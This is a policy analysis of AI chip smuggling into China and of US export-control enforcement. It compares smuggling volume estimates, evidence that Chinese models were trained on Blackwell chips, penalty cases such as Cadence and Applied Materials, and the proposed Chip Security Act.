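CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company orders in bulk from server makers and re-exports part of what it buys. Grunewald and Fist took the number of such companies and the size of their orders from press reports where they could. They also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer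 can advertise chips he does not have. Still, the market had clearly grown. CNAS (2023) had guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year.

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The Super Micro indictment, which became public in March 2026, raised the 2025 estimate from ChinaTalk's simulation by 30%, from 240,000.

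Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing. These come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, so take three quarters, or 106,000.
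2. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 reached China, so take half, or 56,000.
3. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of 192,000.
4. Some allegations will be false or exaggerated. Taking off a fifth leaves about 153,000.
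5. Investigators and journalists miss most smuggling. If they detect a quarter of it, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gave a total of 530,000 smuggled chips. The fifth step, estimating the share of smuggled chips that investigators found, affects the total most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based this detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The total would be about 190,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggled chips, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%.

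For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of distributors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspapers had found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others taking orders for thousands. The estimate came to about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two results are fairly close but not independent, because some of the same chips and news reports went into both.

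Evidence published since then is mixed. Epoch AI had counted 10,000 chips for Aperia, but the 917 servers that Singapore's prosecutors cited in November 2026 would hold only about 7,300. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a gap in trade records that fits large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. An importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since selling controlled chips is legal within China. Some of the gap could be innocent, because countries often record the same trade differently, particularly when goods only pass through a free-trade zone.

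The volume traceable through documents is tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 500 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, which is very likely right.

"Pervasive" reasonably describes the market inside China, where buyers could choose among dozens of dealers, but it fits the known volume less well. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so the estimate based on that list would fall sharply if most of the servers in those two cases turned out to be outside China. Large schemes may also be easier to detect than small ones.

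### Turning money into chips

Prosecutors usually give the value of the servers but not the number of chips, so estimating a chip count requires assuming a price. In the failed Thai orders, English agreed to pay $170 million for 750 servers, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, which hold about 88,000 GPUs at eight per server. The $510 million that prosecutors specifically say went to China would buy about 18,000 GPUs.

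Using other prices changes the estimated number of chips considerably. In June 2026 Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport and valued them at $12.93 million, or about $180,000 per server, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. ByteDance's project with Aolani would cost about $69,000 per chip.

| Source of the price | Per GPU | GPUs for $510 million | GPUs for $2.5 billion |
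|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian seizure | $22,000 | 23,000 | 111,000 |
| Thai orders | $28,000 | 18,000 | 88,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | $31,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Aolani project | $69,000 | 7,000 | 36,000 |

Each row assumes that all the money was spent on GPU servers, and the first two also assume eight GPUs per server. The Thai price is probably too low, because it dates from 2023 and a fifth of those servers held chips that needed no licence. The Aolani price is probably too high, since it may include cooling, network equipment and buildings. At prices between the two, of $300,000 to $500,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs.

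The choice of price affects the estimate of computing power less than the number of chips. At the Thai price, $2.5 billion buys 88,000 H100s. At the Aolani price, it buys only 36,000 chips, but these are B200s, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated the equivalent of 141,000 H100s because it assumed half of the chips were B200s but the average price was only $31,000.

### Shares of China's computing power

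ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power from all sources, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
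| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

If the other three central figures are right, the smuggled share could be between 7% and 36%. Epoch AI's central estimate is higher, at roughly a third, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. The estimate is higher mostly because it leaves out rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's share would be a quarter.

Nearly all the legal imports in the table are chips that needed no licence when China bought them, such as the A100 before October 2022 and almost 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counted no H200s. The 100,000 or so that may have arrived under licence in 2026 would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents, far less than the central estimates for smuggling in 2025 alone. The table also undervalues the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at answering users' questions despite its slow arithmetic.

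Estimates of rented capacity are at least as uncertain as estimates of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the capacity cloud companies had available to rent, so Chinese customers could not realistically have reached it. King thought the true figure was probably near the low end. Even the low figure exceeds both central estimates for smuggled chips, though only barely in Epoch AI's case. Stopping all smuggling would therefore have left Chinese developers with their largest source of American computing power, at least until BIS restricted rentals in November 2026.

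Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be about 3%, or roughly what xAI, an American developer, had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to approach the big American cloud companies. When a security firm found 32 smuggled B300s on China Telecom's network in October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of smuggling's share of the world's supply, but smuggled chips make up a third of what China has on its own soil.

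### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The number of smuggled chips matters less if they are scattered among universities and small companies than if leading developers have them. The best-known claim is that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips. Its unnamed sources said that companies installed the chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited until the server makers had inspected them, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP put the number of chips at "several thousand".

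Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," it said in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The statement disputes the alleged smuggling method but leaves open whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips from another source.

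In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond to questions, and Nvidia declined to comment. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips and claim it had used Huawei's, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

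An official may have intelligence that reporters lack, so the statement carries some weight. But the official was anonymous and gave no evidence, and spoke while Washington was arguing over whether to let Chinese companies buy the H200. Chris McGuire, a critic of those sales, immediately cited the statement as a reason to stop them.

The first published technical evidence came in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. These numbers depend partly on how many calculations the GPU runs in parallel, which differs between chip generations. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original values. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues searched for the settings that best reproduced the traces found in models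 anyone can download.

Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation. The researchers confirmed two of the matches, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash, by running the process on real Blackwell chips. They acknowledge that this supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that the models were also trained on Blackwells. Owen (2026) adds in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the researchers ruled out an AMD chip as the explanation for only one model.

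The bigger limitation is that the traces show what type of chip was used but not where it was. A Blackwell that DeepSeek rented in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one smuggled to Inner Mongolia, and renting was generally legal before November 2026. Rental is the more obvious explanation for Moonshot, which has said it depends on computing power abroad.

DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwell chips by early 2026. The evidence that the chips were in China still comes mainly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported in April that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which supports the reported location but does not show which chips the data centre contains.

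Better evidence that Blackwells are physically in China comes from loan documents, though these do not involve a leading developer. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against equipment in a Shanghai data centre. The filings included a serial number that belongs to a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A second company described a Blackwell server at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025. A borrower could exaggerate what it owns, but giving a bank a false serial number would be risky.

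### Whether smuggled chips make good data centres

Nvidia has argued that building a data centre from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because the company services and supports only authorised products. Failures are routine when thousands of GPUs work together for months, and one faulty part can interrupt the whole job. A buyer without Nvidia's support has to find spare parts and engineers elsewhere. ChinaTalk accepted that it is therefore unclear how much of the smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters, and noted that nobody yet knows how well outside engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware.

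Prices suggest that buyers are able to keep smuggled chips running. According to Epoch AI, the chips sell in China for roughly one and a half to two times what the server maker charges. Few companies would repeatedly pay that much for machines they couldn't keep working.

Jensen Huang has also said that Blackwell systems are too big to smuggle. A GB300 NVL72 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Information's sources partly agreed, saying that smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers because they are easier to move. But the Shanghai loan documents suggest that at least one of the large racks reached China.

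The lack of support probably reduces what China gets from each smuggled chip, especially for training the largest models. It matters much less to a company that runs a finished model on a few dozen servers, where one failure does not stop the other servers.

### "The largest export control violation in U.S. history"

Moolenaar said the Super Micro case "would be" the largest violation of its kind. Two earlier cases used for comparison rank very differently depending on whether they are measured by the goods or the penalty.

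| Case | Value of goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 and 2018 | About $32 million sent to Iran | $892 million, then $1 billion more |
| Seagate, 2023 | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Super Micro defendants | $510 million to $2.5 billion, alleged | None so far |

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty to sending American goods to Iran. Its penalty was large because it had lied to investigators. In 2018, after breaking the terms of its settlement, it had to pay again and put $400 million in escrow. Seagate, an American company, sold 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei without a licence and settled a civil case with BIS.

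By value, the Super Micro case would be more than twice the size of Seagate's if prosecutors showed that nearly all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, and slightly larger if they showed that half did. If they proved only the $510 million, it would be less than half the size of Seagate's. Moolenaar's claim is plausible but unproven. The case cannot set a record by penalty unless the government also pursues a company, because individuals cannot pay penalties as large as ZTE's.

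The committee's own report describes a case that may have involved more computing power than the Super Micro case. TSMC made nearly three million chiplets that reached Huawei through Sophgo, and each Huawei 910B processor uses one. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the chiplets could supply up to a million H100-equivalents, about seven times Epoch AI's count for the Super Micro case. Some of the chiplets would be faulty, and Huawei would need enough memory for the rest. The committee noted that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion, more than three times Seagate's.

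## Inspections, prosecutions and penalties

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in April 2026 that "deterrence is failing". It argued that export crimes are very hard to prove, that enforcement agencies have too few people, and that capped fines give exporters little reason to check their customers. Fines and indictments rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. But most of the civil penalties came from two companies that sold chip design software and chipmaking machines, and those cases did not involve smuggled AI servers.

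### How a violation comes to light

| Step | Who acts | Proof needed | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audit | Seller's compliance staff | Suspicion is enough to refuse a sale | False papers, dishonest insiders |
| Tip | Employees, competitors, the public | None, but investigators must confirm it | Most people who know are profiting |
| Bank report | Banks, which report to the Treasury | Grounds for suspicion | A front company pays in its own name |
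| End-use check | BIS officers abroad | Signs that goods are missing or misused | Few checks, refused or staged visits |
| Civil case | BIS | More likely than not | Shell companies that cannot pay |
| Criminal case | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt, including intent | Defendants abroad, slow courts |

Sellers see an order before the government does, and a company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in the hope of a lower fine. Exyte Management did this after failing to prevent transfers within China to companies on the Entity List. It paid $1.5 million, about a quarter of the $5.7 million maximum given in Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026).

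BIS takes tips from the public through a website and a telephone hotline. An anonymous tip to the police led to the Singapore arrests.

Agents can stop a suspicious shipment long before they can prove a crime. In the financial year to September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and sent 455 warning letters, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year, and it completed 53 civil cases. These figures are weak evidence about AI chips in particular, because they cover all kinds of exports. Those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and machine tools to Russia.

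### End-use checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, although it processed about 30,500 applications in the calendar year. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared.

Analysts in the United States choose the shipments from export records, licences and intelligence reports. After the visit, an analyst proposes one of three ratings:

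- **Favourable:** The buyer is following the rules.
- **Unfavourable:** There are signs of diversion or another violation. The analyst should open an investigative lead and add the buyer to a watch list.
- **Unverified:** The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access. The buyer should still go on the watch list.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that this process often failed for China and Hong Kong. In the 2024 financial year, BIS selected 174 shipments for checks out of nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because most exports to China are ordinary goods that need no licence.

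BIS did worse at following up on its checks. Of the 642 it had selected over five years, 99 were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, analysts had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list, so those buyers could have placed new orders without extra scrutiny. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because their software cannot send reminders about overdue checks.

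BIS accepted the recommendations. But a month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had published another audit that found similar weaknesses in checks related to Russia and Belarus, including in how BIS chose high-risk shipments. This suggests that the problem extends beyond China and has causes other than Beijing's restrictions on visits.

BIS also usually had no licence application to prompt a check on AI servers before delivery in Southeast Asia, because most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026. By the time an officer arrived, a smuggler could have sent the servers to China and, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, put replicas in their place. The November rule gives BIS a chance to visit buyers before delivery. It still exempts buyers with American headquarters, although Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers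 must report those sales.

### Budget, agents and officers abroad

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS says such officers carried out about 88% of the year's checks, which would be roughly 135 per officer. By July 2026, 25 enforcement officials were overseas. In the United States, agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

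In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for a much larger enforcement unit. The table shows his figures, with those for BIS as a whole taken from Torres Trade Law.

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |

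Congress had already approved a 40% increase in the enforcement unit's budget for 2026, from $87 million. BIS had asked for an extra $106 million and got about a third of that. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million in total, 76% more than in 2026. The bill was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year, according to the committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026).

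BIS has a good case for more staff, since it could not keep track of the few checks it had already ordered. It is less clear that 669 is the right number, because the GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's enforcement cases produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 financial year, more than three times the enforcement unit's budget, but a single settlement with Cadence could account for half of that. An agent who spends a year tracing servers through shell companies may recover no money and still do more to stop smuggling than one who secures a large fine.

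### Help from Singapore and Malaysia

American officers abroad cannot arrest anyone, and they need local cooperation to search a warehouse or get company records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs its regional work from an office in the US embassy in Singapore. Within that office's area, BIS lists Singapore and Malaysia as having strategic trade laws. Its total of 1,840 checks is worldwide and does not show how many took place in the region.

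WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) quotes Malaysia's trade minister as saying that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. In July 2025 Malaysia issued a directive that requires companies to notify the trade ministry (MITI) at least 30 days before exporting advanced AI chips or sending them through the country. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* uses the same processing score and the same figure of 4,800 as BIS. Some chips may also need a permit under Malaysia's older list of strategic goods, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips*.

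A smuggler who misdeclares servers will not give the notice the directive requires, so enforcement depends on customs inspections. Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, which is some evidence that officers were looking for smuggled servers.

Singapore has brought more prosecutions, charging five people and six companies with fraud. Its customs service has issued a circular encouraging companies to screen buyers, look for unusual shipping routes and get legal advice on foreign export rules, according to Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*.

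Both countries want data-centre investment from American and Chinese companies, which is likely to limit how strictly they enforce the rules. They would also struggle to identify Chinese buyers. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* points out that many Chinese technology firms own their subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies, so even a willing official may not be able to trace the ultimate parent.

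### Civil and criminal penalties

After an investigation, BIS can bring a civil case, refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution, or both. In a civil case, a company that ships goods without a required licence can be liable even if it made an honest mistake. But when the violation depends on a hidden end user, BIS normally has to show that the seller knew or had reason to know about that user.

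The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal for a transaction of $187,000:

| Unlawful export | Twice its value | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU worth $30,000 | $60,000 | $374,000 |
| One server worth $425,000 | $850,000 | $850,000 |
| Servers worth $510 million | $1.02 billion | $1.02 billion |

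The last row uses the amount that prosecutors in the Super Micro case say went to China in a few weeks. A billion-dollar cap would be high enough to hurt almost any company, though the committee called the caps "tight".

In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for 56 shipments worth about $126 million to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). This was the largest penalty BIS could have sought for those shipments, but it was less than 1% of the company's annual sales of about $28 billion.

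In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who heads BIS's enforcement unit, called for higher penalty limits and compared the $374,000 limit with the one of about $1.2 million per violation under the law on arms exports. Adopting the higher figure would only affect transactions worth less than about $600,000, because the limit on larger ones is already higher. It would help against smugglers who send small parcels of chips, if BIS could collect the fines.

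Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for a criminal violation. The 65 convictions in BIS's 2025 investigations led to a total of 2,668 months in prison, or about three and a half years per conviction. The average is rough because some defendants were companies and others were drug traffickers.

BIS can also take away export privileges through a denial order, which bars a person or company from exporting American goods and bars others from supplying that person or company with them. In 2018 such an order forced ZTE to stop most of its business until it reached a settlement. BIS issued 29 denial orders after convictions in the 2025 financial year. An order can do more damage than a fine to a company that depends on American technology, but the owner of a shell company may register another one.

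### The Cadence settlement

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, received both civil and criminal penalties. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary sold to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, under the name Central South CAD Center. They wrote the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*.

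More than three years after the first unlawful shipment, Cadence froze the account because of its link to the university. It then agreed to transfer the contracts and equipment to Phytium, another company linked to the university. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), Cadence admitted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, involving $45.3 million worth of goods, and two more in the transfer to Phytium.

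In the civil case, BIS had to show only that Cadence had reason to know who the real customer was, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know*. The evidence was strong because Central South shared staff with the university and Cadence had equipment installed on the campus. Cadence also pleaded guilty to one count of criminal conspiracy in July 2025.

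| | Amount | Compared with sales of $45.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72 million | 1.6 times |
| Forfeiture | $45 million | 1 time |
| Civil penalty | $95 million | 2.1 times |
| Total before credits | About $213 million | 4.7 times |
| Amount due | $140.6 million | 3.1 times |

Each agency credited Cadence for part of what it owed the other, which reduced the total by a third. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* describes this as a coordinated resolution, which also requires two audits of Cadence's export compliance. The amount due is almost exactly the civil penalty plus the forfeiture, so the criminal fine added little or nothing. The guilty plea did leave Cadence with a criminal record and cost it the revenue from the sales.

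A penalty of 3.1 times sales is severe, but how well it deters a company that considers only money depends on the company's profit margin and its chance of being punished. Software costs very little to copy, so most of the $45.3 million in sales may have been profit. If all of it was, the penalty makes breaking the law unprofitable on average only when the chance of punishment is above about 32%. For a server maker with a 10% profit margin, that threshold is just over 3%, so the same penalty multiple is a much stronger deterrent.

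The government penalized Cadence almost ten years after its first violation, and the penalty was about 3% of the company's 2024 revenue. Managers who approve an illegal sale may change jobs long before the government acts, and shareholders pay the fine. Prison is a greater threat to individuals than a corporate fine, but the settlement was with the company.

### Is deterrence failing?

BIS's investigations produced 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million. Kessler presented the increase as proof of stronger enforcement, while the committee treated the growing number of cases as a sign of failure.

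The penalties are poor evidence for either view because a few companies account for most of the total. Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. Kessler said in July 2026 that BIS had already doubled the 2025 total, but the Applied Materials settlement alone was more than twice that total. These cases also concern old sales. Woolley (2026), writing for the research company Kharon, describes the penalties of early 2026 as the result of long-term investigations, nearly all involving SMIC.

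Other kinds of evidence could help separate more smuggling from better enforcement:

- **Random checks:** If BIS inspected a random sample of AI server shipments each year, a rising share of missing servers would indicate more diversion. The current checks concentrate on suspicious buyers, so their results also change when BIS gets better at choosing targets.
- **Dates of the offences:** Counting cases by when the smuggling happened would show whether prosecutors were catching up with old schemes. The ALX, Janford, Singapore and Thai schemes allegedly began in 2022 or 2023, but Hsu's orders in the Houston case ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Recent years would always look too low, however, because investigators take time to find new schemes.
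- **Black-market prices:** Riskier smuggling should raise the extra amount that Chinese buyers pay, unless demand falls or legal supply grows. Epoch AI's estimate of one and a half to two times the normal price is useful, but a trend would require comparable prices from several years.
- **Independent estimates of volume:** ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was more than twice the CNAS estimate for 2024. But ChinaTalk raised its figure because of the Super Micro indictment, so it cannot fully separate smuggling from detection.

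The available evidence suggests that AI chip smuggling grew in 2025 and that the government also pursued it harder. That growth shows that the threat of punishment did not stop smugglers, but it is too early to judge the tougher approach. By the committee's count, only one of its six smuggling cases had produced a guilty plea by April 2026. Few people had gone to prison for exporting AI chips before 2025, so the United States had barely tried to deter smugglers until then.

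### Civil cases and exporters' objections

Alperovitch wanted BIS to bring more civil cases because criminal cases are slow, expensive and harder to prove. He accepted that criminal prosecution was right for the worst violations. A company that prosecutors could not convict might still pay a large fine, lose its export privileges or government contracts, and suffer from the publicity.

This is a good way to influence server makers, cloud companies and large resellers, which have money and reputations to lose. They also control the supply that smugglers need. It would do less against a company like Janford Realtor, which had no real business to protect. The threat of prison matters more to the people who run such fronts.

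Exporters complain that BIS is hiring people to punish mistakes but not to help companies avoid them. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the 2027 budget statement does not mention expanding guidance, outreach or licensing support. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that penalties were rising while government training had slowed. BIS fined Exyte even though it had reported its own violations, which could discourage other companies from reporting theirs.

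BIS's service looks better in its own figures. Its staff answered 35,516 enquiries in the 2025 financial year, about 4,800 more than the year before, and licence decisions took an average of 62 days in calendar 2025, up from 60 in 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports slower licensing and less contact with the public amid high staff turnover. Averages can hide long delays for difficult applications, which matter most for chips. The exporters' complaint is a reason to fund guidance as well as agents, but it has little to do with people who forge end-user papers.

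### The subsidiaries rule and the STOP Shells Act

The STOP Shells Act (H.R. 4530) would write into law a September 2025 BIS rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed firms. Without that rule, a subsidiary that is not itself listed can often buy goods that its parent cannot.

BIS counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed firms. If one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 25%, the rule covers the business because their combined share is 55%. Rajah & Tann's *US Extends Export Restrictions to Affiliates of Restricted Parties* explains that the Treasury has long applied the same test to financial sanctions.

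The 50% Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce.

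The committee described the bill as codifying Commerce Department rules but did not mention that BIS had suspended them. Passing the bill would therefore change policy, and could make it harder for the president to offer another suspension in trade talks. The bill would help against blacklisted companies that buy through subsidiaries they openly own, but its ownership test would not cover a smuggler whose front company belongs to a friend or an employee.

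### Personal certification and a trade-crimes task force

The committee also wanted chief executives to sign certain licence applications personally, certifying that the application was accurate, that the company had investigated the buyer properly and that it had controls to prevent diversion. A knowingly or recklessly false certificate could lead to civil or criminal penalties. This would address the problem in the Cadence case, where the company was penalised for what its employees had done.

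The requirement would cover only licences for military end users and other high-risk licences. It would not have applied to Company-1's purchases from Super Micro, which on paper needed no licence. BIS's November 2026 rule makes the requirement more useful, because many sales to Southeast Asia now require an application that an executive could sign.

On 31 August 2026 the House passed the Protecting American Industry and Labor from International Trade Crimes Act, which would create a Justice Department task force on trade crimes by Chinese companies. Moolenaar led the bill with Republican Ashley Hinson and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

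A dedicated task force could build the expertise in shipping records, shell companies and foreign bank accounts that prosecutors need in most chip cases. But it would also handle tariff evasion and money laundering. Tariff cases are far more common and bring in revenue, so the task force could spend little time on chip smuggling unless the Justice Department made it a priority.

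## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

In the 2025 financial year, BIS made fewer than 2,000 visits to check on exported goods of every kind, far too few to keep track of AI chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted a technical check as well, and urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act (S. 1705 and H.R. 3447). The act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether they had gone to a forbidden destination. The main candidate is location verification, which estimates where a chip is. Alperovitch called it "the most promising near-term tool" against smuggling.

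### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show, as reliably as existing techniques allow, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. In practice, chipmakers such as Nvidia and the companies that ship servers would have to do the work.

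The revised bill gives the government much more time than the original did. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Require reports of failures and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
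| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones not until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and Commerce could act sooner.

Commerce would also choose the mechanism. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, written statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Any one of these would satisfy the bill. This is its biggest weakness, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly staged dummy servers for inspectors, and English signed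 false end-user certificates in the Thai case. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice so that buyers cannot prepare. If Commerce settled for announced visits or signed statements, the act would add little to existing checks.

The duty to report is stricter. Whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, the company would have a reasonable time to fix any fault and would then have to tell BIS. BIS would therefore learn about chips that had stopped responding, as well as those that responded from the wrong place.

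Alperovitch told the hearing that the version of the bill before the select committee in April 2026 was an investigative tool that would give exporters, and potentially BIS, more information about where chips are. He said it was "not a kill switch" and would not stop a chip from working in any particular country.

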